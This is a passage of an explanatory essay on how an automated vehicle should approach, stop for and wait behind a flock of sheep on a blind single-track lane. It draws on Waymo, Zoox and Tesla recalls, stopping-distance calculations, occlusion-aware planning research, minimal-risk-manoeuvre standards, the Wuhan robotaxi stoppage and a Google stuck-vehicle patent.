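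An earlier Zoox recall is more relevant to a lamb lying beside a wheel. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes how a vehicle that was standing still, moving at less than 0.5 m/s or about to set off could, in rare cases, lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive on. Zoox considered this loss of tracking highly unlikely while the vehicle was moving, so the defect mainly affected vehicles at or near a standstill, when a cautious vehicle seems safest.

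The software had detected the person and then lost them without treating the loss as a problem. A monitor for this is fairly simple. If a tracked object disappears close to the vehicle and no sensor has recorded it moving away, the software should assume it is still there. The rule applies equally well to sheep, but a vehicle among sixty of them would constantly lose track of individual animals and might stay stopped long after they had all gone.

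### Closed lanes that the fleet kept entering

Waymo's trouble with roadworks is the longest of these cases. In Phoenix, one of its vehicles on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones on a freeway. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the response to closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. CBS News quotes Elliot Slade, a passenger in an incident that month, as saying that the vehicle "sped up" with signs, lights and police in the distance.

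The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the defect to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The report describes vehicles in Phoenix that did not recognise the closure, but it leaves both causes open for the Bay Area, so it is unclear how many of the seven had detected the roadworks and driven in anyway. The two causes are hard to tell apart from outside, since a vehicle that gives a cone too little weight behaves much like one that has missed it.

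The June update addressed both causes. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made the vehicle slow down when it detects that it "may be" in one. The last change is the most relevant to unfamiliar scenes because the vehicle responds while it is still uncertain. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the update by 29 June.

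The incidents resumed in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three vehicles entered an active construction zone on US Route 101. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The 9 November incidents came three days after Waymo had adjusted where its vehicles could drive to reduce this risk, according to Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* ("But why do Waymo's robotaxis struggle so much on the motorway?").

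On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets the same day but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November, together with one about officers directing traffic by hand. The closed-lane recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. By 30 November, Waymo still had no final remedy, and Rivers describes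 the removal of freeway driving as the interim measure.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. The eleven incidents in about six weeks may be a small share of the closures the fleet met, but nobody has published the total, so the failure rate is unknown. However, the failure returned after the mitigations in April, the software update in June and the adjustment in November. Fixing the scenes a developer has collected may not prepare the vehicle for a new arrangement of cones.

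Clubic reports that Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks Waymo's move to end-to-end AI, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers, has left its system vulnerable to subtle details such as a gap between two cones. A familiar object in an unusual setting can cause such a system to make mistakes. Waymo does not give this explanation in its recall documents.

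Whatever the cause, the gap between cones is the part of the case that best fits the lane. Like a row of cones, a flock that has begun to spread out is a barrier with gaps in it. Software that looks for free space wide enough for a car could find some between two groups of sheep and steer the car in, even though the herder expects it to wait. The animals could then close in around it. Other parts of the case fit less well. Highway authorities plan most closures in advance and can send them to a mapping service. A car on a freeway also has fast traffic behind it, so it has some reason to weigh other hazards against the cones. On the lane, the only other hazard to weigh against the sheep might be a car coming round the bend behind.

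### Tesla's warning system in glare, fog and dust

The American investigation of Tesla concerns a runtime monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is driver assistance, so the person at the wheel has to take over when the cameras can't see well enough. When Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in 2021, it added a "degradation detection system" to warn the driver when the view was poor.

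NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, after four reported crashes, and upgraded it on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's records contained further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

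Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In the document that closed the preliminary stage, NHTSA says that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

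These findings are allegations under investigation, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion. In July it sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). Tesla had until 23 September to answer eight of them, according to the agency's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) describes a later crash, on 13 October, in which a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was engaged, so the crash is not yet evidence about the monitor.

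NHTSA's questions are a good specification for any monitor. The agency asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, to alert the driver, and to hand over control. If recognition and the alert take one second each and the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car at 60 km/h travels 58 m before anyone brakes, so even a correct warning about a flock 40 m away would come too late.

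The glare, fog and dust in the Tesla crashes spoil the image itself, so software can look for washed-out pixels or low contrast. Sixty sheep in daylight, however, leave the image sharp and well lit. A monitor that checks only picture quality would report an excellent view even when the vehicle can't detect any tarmac beyond the first row of sheep. The vehicle therefore has to measure how much road it can detect, regardless of the state of its cameras.

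## How fast should it approach, and where should it stop?

A vehicle's highest safe speed is one from which it can stop within the length of road it can detect. In the lane, it has to slow down before the bend, because it may be too late once the sheep are in view.

### The speed that the view allows

A stop has two parts. For a reaction time *t*, while the software interprets the scene and the brakes build up pressure, the vehicle carries on at its original speed *v*. It then slows down at a rate *a*:

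stopping distance = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

Suppose an ADS reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop on dry tarmac. From 60 km/h, it travels 8 m before the brakes take effect and 35 m afterwards, for a total of 43 m. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so stopping from 30 km/h takes only 13 m in total.

Solving for *v* gives the highest speed for a clear view of length *D*:

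*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*

If a hedge and a slight rise leave 25 m of the lane in view, the vehicle can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 44 km/h or less. If it came round the bend at 60 km/h, it would still be doing 43 km/h when it reached the first sheep. Braking twice as hard would reduce the impact speed to 12 km/h.

A car could also be coming round the bend. Two cars 1.9 m wide can't pass on 3.5 m of tarmac, so both have to stop before they meet. If the oncoming driver needs half of the 25 m, the ADS has 12.5 m left, and its limit falls to about 30 km/h.

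All of this assumes good grip, but rain and the mud and dung a flock leaves behind reduce it. The table repeats the calculation with lower braking rates, which are plausible round figures rather than measurements.

| Surface and assumed braking | Stopping distance from 60 km/h | Limit with 25 m in view | Limit with half of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry tarmac, 4 m/s² | 43 m | 44 km/h | 30 km/h |
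| Wet tarmac, 3 m/s² | 55 m | 39 km/h | 26 km/h |
| Mud, 2 m/s² | 78 m | 33 km/h | 22 km/h |

A downhill slope of 1 in 10 reduces braking deceleration by another 1 m/s². Stopping from 60 km/h on a muddy descent would then take almost 150 m. Cornering also uses grip. If the tyres can supply 4 m/s² in total and the bend has a radius of 60 m, turning at 44 km/h takes 2.5 m/s² and leaves only 3.1 m/s² for braking.

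The vehicle cannot measure grip directly until it brakes. Braking gently on the approach, at 1 m/s² for example, only confirms that the road can supply at least that much deceleration there, and the mud is likely to be thickest close to the sheep. A cautious designer would assume the grip figure for mud on any farm lane with dirty tarmac and accept the lost time.

The vehicle shouldn't plan to use the whole 25 m, either. To stop 5 m short of the flock if the sheep are walking towards it at 1.2 m/s while it brakes, it must lower its maximum speed on a dry road from 44 to about 35 km/h. A human driver who took 1.5 seconds to react, with the same braking and no margin, would be limited to 34 km/h. The software's faster reaction therefore allows it to keep the margin but not to drive much faster.

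### Road users that the vehicle cannot see yet

The calculation so far treats the end of the view as a fixed obstacle. That is right for a flock standing still, but hidden road users can also move into the vehicle's path, so a planner needs an assumption about how fast they might do so.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal rules for driving so that the vehicle would not be to blame for a crash. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains the RSS following-distance rule, which resembles the stopping-distance formula but allows for the vehicle accelerating as hard as it can during the reaction time, before the brakes take effect. If the vehicle can accelerate at 2 m/s², the distance needed to stop from 60 km/h rises from 43 m to 48 m.

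For hidden objects, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines the exposure time as the first moment when nothing blocks the line of sight. If the situation is already dangerous at that moment, braking correctly afterwards may not be enough, and blame depends on whether someone was driving unreasonably fast beforehand. This reasoning fits the bend, where a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h makes its mistake before any sheep is visible.

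It is harder to define what counts as unreasonable. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists "Be careful of areas with limited visibility" among the RSS rules, but leaves it out of the analysis as too vague to formalise. RSS has a more exact test for pedestrians, which requires the vehicle's average speed between exposure and collision to be lower than the pedestrian's. A vehicle that brakes steadily to a halt averages half its initial speed, so it would have to start below 10 km/h to meet the test for someone walking at 5 km/h. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) likewise notes that RSS may require less than 10 km/h near hidden areas before anyone has appeared.

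That paper's more basic criticism is that RSS is designed mainly to exclude responsibility, which is not the same as showing that the risk is acceptable. The difference matters for livestock because a vehicle may be blameless when it kills a lamb that bolts through a hedge, but the farmer still loses the animal.

Occlusion-aware planners account for possible hidden road users when choosing a speed. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes one that builds a tree of possible speed profiles for the next 5 seconds. The planner keeps a branch only if it is free of collisions in the expected future, in which nothing emerges from the hidden area, and if an emergency stop from the end of the branch would avoid every position that a hidden vehicle could have reached by then. It then picks the remaining branch that is smoothest and closest to the desired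 speed.

The researchers simulated a car approaching a crest at 50 km/h, with a desired speed of 54 km/h and a maximum braking rate of 5 m/s². The crest shortened its view from 50 m to 15 m. In one version the road beyond was empty, and in the other a stationary car stood just out of sight. They compared three planners:

- A planner that considered only visible objects held its speed and could not stop for the hidden car.
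- The same planner with a safety filter drove normally for about two seconds, then braked as hard as it could, whether or not a car was there. If the road was empty, it accelerated sharply until the filter stepped in again.
- The occlusion-aware planner slowed down early and smoothly, and it was able to stop when the hidden car appeared.

The numbers match the simple formula. With the planner's 0.2-second delay, a car travelling at 54 km/h takes 25.5 m to stop, and a car that can see only 15 m ahead can travel at about 41 km/h and still stop within that distance. The third planner improves on the second by avoiding a needless emergency stop at every crest, which would be a problem on a road with other traffic.

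This is the closest experiment to the flock behind the bend, because the hazard was stationary and filled the lane. But it was a single simulated scenario, and the sensors perfectly detected everything in their line of sight. Nyberg and colleagues also gave the planner the position of the crest in advance, so a vehicle in the lane would need a map of the bend or some other way to predict that its view is about to shrink. Their hidden vehicles could stand still or drive away but never approach, so the planner would have to assume a wider range of speeds to handle an oncoming car on a single-track road.

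This kind of planning did worse in a much harder set of simulations. In *OnCue*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) inserted hidden pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic and controlled when each one came into view. One group of tests used encounters in which a search of up to 1,316 manoeuvres found no safe response once the hazard appeared, although there would have been one if the hazard had been visible earlier. The table compares three versions of a simple rule-based planner. The distances are medians for the first 4 seconds with the hazard removed, so they show how much progress each planner gives up.

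| Planner | Collisions with hidden pedestrians | Distance in 4 s | Collisions with hidden vehicles | Distance in 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to visible traffic only | 100% | 40.9 m | 100% | 62.7 m |
| Same, but drives more slowly | 11.6% | 23.9 m | 11.1% | 36.7 m |
| Same, but imagines hidden hazards | 23.7% | 17.1 m | 16.0% | 49.3 m |

The 100 per cent in the first row is largely a result of how the researchers chose the tests, so the other two rows are more informative. Driving slowly prevented more collisions than imagining hazards, and around pedestrians it also reduced the distance covered by less. Around vehicles, the occlusion-aware version covered a third more distance but had a few more collisions. There were only 61 pedestrian and 31 vehicle tests, so the smaller differences could be chance. Still, the results suggest that a designer who has not modelled livestock carefully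 should start with a low speed limit on narrow lanes.

Ma and colleagues also varied the time between exposure and contact. When that time rose from 1 second to 3, one planner's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1 to 5.5 per cent. In the lane, a car covers 25 m of visible road in 1.5 seconds at 60 km/h and in 3 seconds at 30 km/h. LatentDriver, a learned planner, did worse with more time, apparently because in the shortest encounters it had often driven past before the cyclist arrived, which a car could not do with sixty sheep.

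This kind of caution slows the car down. After Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on examples of safe avoidance, its collision rate in tests where it could still react was 23.7 per cent, against 78.4 per cent for a version trained only on ordinary driving. When there was no hazard, the distance it covered in 8 seconds fell from 71.1 to 58.4 m. That would annoy passengers on a clear road, but it adds little time to the journey on a lane where each bend lasts a few seconds.

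### Four things to do in front of a flock

A vehicle that has come round the bend at a sensible speed can brake in its lane, pull on to the verge, steer around the animals or reverse. Braking in the lane has the large advantage of keeping the vehicle on ground it has already identified as tarmac. The other options all depend on ground or traffic it cannot see.

Pulling over in the lane achieves almost nothing. A car with its left wheels at the edge of the tarmac leaves 1.6 m on the other side, which is enough for sheep but not for another car. To leave 1.9 m, it would have to hang at least 30 cm over the ditch. If the ditch is half a metre deep and the wheels are 1.6 m apart, the car will tilt by about 18 degrees when its left wheels drop in. At walking pace, it will then be stuck until a tractor pulls it out. At a higher speed, the wheels can dig into the far bank and tip the car over.

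The sensors can't detect a ditch full of grass, so the vehicle should treat a verge as unusable unless a survey has shown that it is firm. Field gateways and passing places are exceptions because they are usually hard ground and can be mapped. If the map shows one just before the flock, the vehicle could stop there and leave the lane open.

After stopping, the vehicle could reverse round the bend to a place where following drivers would see it sooner, but it would have to travel the wrong way through the blind part of the road to get there. Backing up 20 m at 1.5 m/s takes 13 seconds, and any car that arrives in that time has less distance to stop than if the vehicle had stayed put. Reversing makes sense if someone can watch the road behind, or if the animals are about to be crushed against the bumper.

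Braking in the lane also has a serious weakness, because a car stopped just beyond a bend is the kind of hidden hazard that the planners above must allow for. Suppose a human driver follows at 60 km/h, also with 25 m of view, and takes 1.5 seconds to react. The driver covers those 25 m before braking and hits the stopped car at full speed. With hard braking at 7 m/s², the driver could stop in time only from 39 km/h or less, and would need a view of about 45 m to stop from 60 km/h.

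This is more likely with heavier traffic or a longer wait. If ten cars an hour use the lane in that direction, at random intervals, the chance that at least one arrives during a five-minute stop is 57 per cent. With two cars an hour it is 15 per cent. Most drivers who know the lane will slow down for the bend, so only a fraction of those arrivals are dangerous, but the vehicle can't control whether the next one is.

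The vehicle does have some choice about where in the lane it stops. If the lane runs straight after the bend, following drivers can see the vehicle from further away if it stops further along the straight. Stopping 15 m short of the sheep instead of 5 m would leave 10 m less straight road behind it. The usual advice to leave animals plenty of room therefore conflicts with the need to be visible from behind, and the right gap is probably the smallest one that keeps the flock calm and the nearest animals in the sensors' view. Hazard lights help a following driver only once the car is visible, except perhaps at night, when they light up the hedge. The better solution is a warning before the bend, from a herder's transmitter or a second person on foot, so that the vehicle can stop before entering the bend.

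### Swerving, and whose safety comes first

Drivers swerve for animals because, at speed, swerving takes less road than stopping. Moving sideways by a distance *y* and straightening up again, with a sideways acceleration *a*, takes 2√(*y*/*a*). Moving 1.5 m at 4 m/s² therefore takes 1.2 seconds. With a reaction time of half a second, swerving takes 29 m of road at 60 km/h, while stopping takes 43 m. At 30 km/h, swerving takes 14 m and stopping 13 m. The two distances are equal at about 35 km/h, so a vehicle that has kept its speed down to suit the view has little reason to swerve.

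The sheep fill the lane from edge to edge, so swerving to spare them would mean driving into the ditch and putting the passengers at risk.

In 2017, an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, ranked human life above animals and property. When a dangerous situation has become unavoidable, an automated system should accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. By this rule, a vehicle with passengers must not drive into the ditch to save the sheep. One of the RSS rules leads to the same result, because it requires a vehicle to avoid an accident only if it can do so without causing another.

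One objection to the ranking is that it compares kinds of harm but ignores their likelihood and size. Suppose a hard stop would certainly save twenty sheep but carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the driver behind a stiff neck. The ranking, if applied strictly, would have the vehicle drive into the flock. Anyone who thinks animal suffering matters in itself will find that absurd, and so will many people who care only about the farmer's livelihood. Society already accepts small risks to people for much smaller benefits, such as a faster journey.

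The commission's simple ranking can fairly be defended as a limit on swerving into ditches. Defenders can say that the commission had in mind conflicts where someone is likely to be hurt, and that the ranking protects passengers from a designer's personal view of what a sheep is worth. But the ranking is a poor guide to how hard to brake, where the probabilities of harm are small on both sides. For braking, weighing each harm by its likelihood, with a very high weight on human injury, seems to better reflect what the commission was trying to protect. Braking for the animals will also usually protect a person, because a flock has a herder whom the sheep may partly hide.

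The ranking also doesn't settle what an empty robotaxi should do. Driving it into the ditch would damage property to spare animals, and the commission ranks both below human life but not against each other. A designer might reasonably prefer to lose the car. But software that is allowed to leave the road when the cabin is empty must reliably detect whether anyone is in the cabin or on the verge.

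### The stops that the standards describe

All of this concerns an ADS that is working normally. If it can no longer drive, for example because the flock has made it lose its position in the lane, it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is the driving that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the international standard numbered 23793-1, classifies these manoeuvres for cars and other light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5:

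- Type 1 is a straight stop.
- Type 2 is an in-lane stop.
- Type 3 is a road shoulder stop. ISO left this to a second part, which it registered as a project in August 2024.

A straight stop is for a vehicle that can brake but cannot follow the road. That may be tolerable for a few seconds on a motorway. On a bend with a radius of 60 m, a car going straight on from the middle of the lane has a wheel at the edge of the ditch after about 10 m, and it needs 25 m to stop from 44 km/h. An in-lane stop is the obvious choice on a lane like this, but the ADS must know where the lane goes, and losing that knowledge may be what triggered the manoeuvre. A path remembered from a second or two earlier would be enough if the vehicle was going slowly. A shoulder stop is possible only where the road has a shoulder.

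The standard sets minimum requirements for carrying out a manoeuvre, and its framework covers how to choose between types of manoeuvre and how to change from one to another. It does not cover when to begin. ISO excludes that decision from the scope because so many different events can lead to a stop, and the industry has not agreed on how to classify them. With a flock, deciding when the sheep are reason enough to give up on the trip is harder than braking in the lane, which is a long-established skill.

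UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 automated lane keeping on motorway-type roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. If the person in the driver's seat does not respond to a takeover request within about ten seconds, the system begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It slows down within its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and switches on the hazard lights. If the lane markings are not visible, it must follow an appropriate path that takes account of the traffic and the road layout.

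The regulation separates this from an emergency manoeuvre, which is for an imminent collision that the vehicle could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². This distinction is a good test of approach speed. A vehicle travelling at 44 km/h that first detects the flock 25 m ahead can stop in time by braking at 4 m/s², so it needs no emergency manoeuvre. At 60 km/h, it would have to brake at 8.3 m/s². An ADS that regularly needed emergency braking at bends would be approaching them too fast, even if it never hit anything.

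Regulation 157 does not allow the systems it covers to drive on farm lanes, and it does not apply to robotaxis. It also relies on a person in the driver's seat who can take over after the stop. A driverless car has no such person, which has led to a dispute about whether stopping in its lane should count as a safe state.

### Does a stop in a live lane count?

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who writes about automated driving, wants the SAE taxonomy to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. His commentary for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society separates two meanings of the term that he thinks SAE has merged. The attainable condition is the best stop the ADS can make in its present state, including any faults. The expected condition is the stop a working ADS could make, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. His standard applies to the expected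 condition and would require the vehicle to stop outside any active traffic lane unless the road or a mechanical fault prevents it.

Three of Smith's examples show how this would work. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car physically can't reach the shoulder, so stopping in the lane meets the expectation. The same is true if a blizzard or a crash blocks a narrow road for everyone. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, and the ADS stops in its lane because it can't determine whether the way to the shoulder is clear, it falls short of the expectation, since the car can still move and the road has a shoulder. Smith accepts that stopping may then be the best available choice, but argues that it is still a failure.

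Smith also makes a logical argument. If any stop that the ADS can manage counts as a minimal risk condition, every system that can brake to a halt qualifies as Level 4, leaving none at Level 3, which relies on a human for the fallback. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written after a power cut in San Francisco left robotaxis standing in the road, applies this argument to remote help. A vehicle that waits for advice in an active lane, where a human driver would not have stopped, is arguably only Level 3. Smith adds that he has been pushing for a minimum standard for the condition for four years, and regrets that the term may change to "mitigated risk condition".

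SAE International's 2021 edition supports the contrary case. It states that the form of the stop varies with the failure, the design domain and the conditions at the time, and that the vehicle may stop within its current travel path. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) also tied the stop to the environment and the state of the vehicle. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition*, an entry in a European glossary, gives the example of a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, which might be right to stop immediately. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might drive to the hard shoulder instead.

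One safety argument for this flexibility is that an ADS that has lost its sensors may do far more harm by crossing two lanes to reach a shoulder than by stopping where it is. A minimum requirement that counted every in-lane stop as a failure could tempt developers to have the ADS attempt the crossing, or pull on to the grass in the lane with the hidden ditch. The taxonomy also isn't a safety standard, so a regulator may be better placed to set a minimum requirement. And Smith concedes that it's hard to draw a line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator, for instance, could belong to either.

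The first argument is weaker than it looks, because Smith does not ask a damaged ADS to attempt the crossing. He wants it to make the safest stop it can reach and its developer to record that stop as a shortfall. That seems right, and it would be little trouble for a careful developer. If every halt counts as success, developers have no reason to fit the spare sensor that would have got the car to the shoulder. His opponents have the stronger argument about which document to use, because defining a stop as a shortfall does not oblige anyone to correct it.

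Smith's blocked-road example applies directly to the sheep. A vehicle that ends its trip in the lane because the flock leaves no way through meets even the stricter test, since a human driver would have stopped in the same place. But if the sheep move on and a gateway lies open 10 m ahead, the vehicle may still stay in the lane because its software has not found the tarmac again. From that moment the stop falls below Smith's minimum standard, because only the vehicle's own limits are keeping it in an active lane.

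### A hundred robotaxis stop in Wuhan

The largest demonstration that stopping can cause problems came on 31 March 2026 in Wuhan, China, when robotaxis from the internet company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped across the city, some of them on fast elevated roads. Traffic police began receiving reports around 8:57 p.m., and videos showed the cars standing with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) puts the number of stopped cars at more than 100.

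During a Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan, the doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out because their taxi had stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. Local media reported that some people were trapped for nearly two hours, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*.

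Police said nobody was hurt. There seem to have been collisions, but the evidence is second-hand. Adevărul's *Haos în traficul din Wuhan, după ce robotaxiurile s-au oprit brusc* ("Chaos in Wuhan traffic after robotaxis stop suddenly") mentions minor ones, based on social media videos that Channel News Asia had described. A commentary on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) ("A hundred days since Apollo Go broke down in Wuhan"), refers to several rear-end crashes in which following drivers could not avoid the stopped cars.

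The same commentary blames a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which set off a "minimal risk" routine that stopped each car where it was. If so, the cars behaved as intended and the fault was in the design. Police gave only a "system failure" as the preliminary cause. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) ("Users find Apollo Go cars available in parts of Wuhan") reports that Apollo Go had still not published an explanation in September, so the cloud server explanation remains unconfirmed.

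These stops failed Smith's test, unless some mechanical fault had disabled a hundred cars at once, because the roads were open and human drivers were using them. Baidu's roughly 100 stops in busy traffic led to no reported injuries, but that gives little reassurance about a manoeuvre that is supposed to minimise risk. Even if the stops were independent, 100 stops without an injury are compatible with a true injury rate of up to about 3 per cent per stop, and these all happened on one evening in one city.

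The stoppage also led Apollo Go to suspend its service in Wuhan the next day. Service resumed only in August, in some outlying districts. China also stopped granting robotaxi authorisations for several months, according to San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* ("China again allows robotaxis on the road after the incidents"). According to the Ifeng commentary, the June draft of China's new safety standard requires an ADS to respond reasonably using its own onboard systems when communications or remote assistance fail.

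A stop on a farm lane poses similar problems for people to those in the Wuhan case. A passenger in a car stopped just beyond a blind bend has the same reason as those on the ring road to hesitate before getting out, and a following driver has the same difficulty in stopping, with no second lane to escape into. The cases differ in cause, because sheep really do block the road, and in scale, because one car on a farm lane does not bring a city to a standstill. A fleet could cause disruption closer to Wuhan's if all its vehicles treated flocks the same way. If farmers across a district were moving animals to market on the same day, a rule that ended every trip that met a flock with a stop in the lane would leave a line of empty cars on the roads the farmers needed.

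## What should it do once it has stopped?

A car that has stopped in front of sixty sheep may only need to wait a minute, or it may be stuck until somebody helps, and the two situations look the same at first. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, was working on how to tell them apart more than a decade ago. *Detecting that an autonomous vehicle is in a stuck condition* (Herbach and Fairfield, 2015) describes a procedure that Google patented, and one of its worked examples is a road blocked by "bovines" and "calves".

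### Google's test for a stuck vehicle

Herbach and Fairfield call a vehicle stuck when it can't follow its planned path without relaxing one of its own rules, such as "stay on the road" or "do not back up while on the road". A plain timer is a poor test for this. If it runs for 5 seconds, the vehicle raises an alarm at every red light. If it runs for 10 minutes, the vehicle spends 10 minutes behind a double-parked car on an empty street. Their procedure therefore looks for the reason for the stop before it starts the clock:

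1. Check that the vehicle's speed is at or below a threshold and is not rising. The patent's claims allow a threshold of up to 3 m/s.
2. Check for a traffic light, stop sign or warning sign that explains the stop. If there is one, the vehicle is not stuck, unless the stop lasts unusually long.
3. Check whether the vehicle is waiting for its passenger, for example to enter a destination.
4. Identify the cause, such as a pedestrian, another vehicle or an unknown object.
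5. Start a timer that depends on the cause. The example times are 8 seconds for a vehicle, 12 for an unknown object and 18 for a pedestrian.
6. When the timer runs out, check whether the same cause is still holding the vehicle up. If it is, call for assistance.

If the stop has several causes, the vehicle can run a timer for each and call when the first one expires. It can cancel the call if it starts moving again.

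The example times include none for animals, so suppose the software treats the flock as an unknown object and calls for help after 12 seconds. The sheep walk towards the car and file past it through the 0.8 m of tarmac on each side. At 1.2 m/s, with each sheep taking up 1.7 m of its queue, the last one clears the back of the car after about 45 seconds. The vehicle would therefore call for help with nearly three-quarters of the flock still to come, even though nothing was wrong.

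The last step also depends on what counts as the same cause. If each sheep is a separate cause, the timer restarts about every second and never runs out, even if the flock is going nowhere. If the whole flock is one cause, the timer runs out even while the sheep are passing steadily. A designer could avoid both errors by measuring progress and restarting the timer whenever a few more sheep have passed the rear bumper.

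In the patent's cattle scene, two adult animals and two calves are crossing the road between a pair of gates. Only one adult is still in the way when the vehicle gets help. After 45 seconds, the vehicle proposes a curved path around it at no more than 1.2 m/s. The remote expert judges the path too close to the animal and draws a wider one. Software can plan such a path by giving each point on the road a height, lowest in the middle of the lane and higher near the edges and each animal, then searching for the lowest route. That works for one cow on a wide road, but in the example lane, sixty sheep and the two edges would leave no low route, and the vehicle should wait.

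A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, but it isn't evidence that the owner built it. Herbach and Fairfield also present their times as examples that could change. Waymo's cars do get help from remote staff in service. Waymo told California's utilities regulator in a filing that, without an expert review of each stoppage, it can't always be certain this help was necessary. That would be consistent with a test that triggers requests for help too readily, but it doesn't show whether Waymo's taxis use these timers or have any rule for cattle.

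### Waiting, reversing and turning back

By default, the car should wait with its headlights dipped and its horn silent, so that the person who knows the sheep can handle them. A short wait is less risky than it may seem. If ten cars an hour use the lane in the same direction, the chance that one comes round the bend behind is 12 per cent during a 45-second stop and 57 per cent during a five-minute stop.

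A flock that is walking away takes longer to clear the road. Sheep going to a field 300 m ahead need about four minutes to reach it. The car can wait for a gap to open and then follow slowly, which also takes it further from the blind bend.

The ground poses little risk when the car reverses to a passing place, because the car can retrace its own wheel tracks over tarmac it has just driven on. The danger is traffic coming round the bend, so somebody needs to watch the road behind, especially as reversing 60 m at 1.5 m/s takes 40 seconds. Sheep that have already passed the car are another reason to check before reversing.

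A vehicle must also be able to reverse when someone in charge asks. According to Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written summary of reporting by TechCrunch, police directed traffic on a Californian freeway to back away from a grass fire in August 2025, but a Waymo taxi could not. An officer spent about half an hour moving the car by hand. The source is weak, but a similar situation could arise in a lane, where a herder with sixty frightened sheep may need a car to back up 10 m.

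Turning round is harder still. A car 4.5 m long can't turn across tarmac 3.5 m wide with a ditch on each side, so it would have to reverse to a gateway with firm ground and turn there. If the flock has 500 m to walk, the wait is about seven minutes. A 6 km detour at 50 km/h takes just as long, before counting the time spent reversing. On most farm lanes the car would gain little by turning round, but it may be worthwhile if the flock is settling down to graze the verge, because the wait could be much longer.

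### How sheep react to a car that creeps

The automated driver could creep forward, as human drivers do, and the animals will often part. Livestock handlers explain when animals will move in terms of flight distance, the range at which an animal begins to move away from an approaching person. This may be a metre or two for sheep that people handle every day and tens of metres for hill sheep that rarely meet anyone. It grows when the animal is alarmed. A handler steps just inside this distance to make the animal walk on, and steps back out to let it stop. If the handler moves much closer, the animal bolts or turns and runs back past them.

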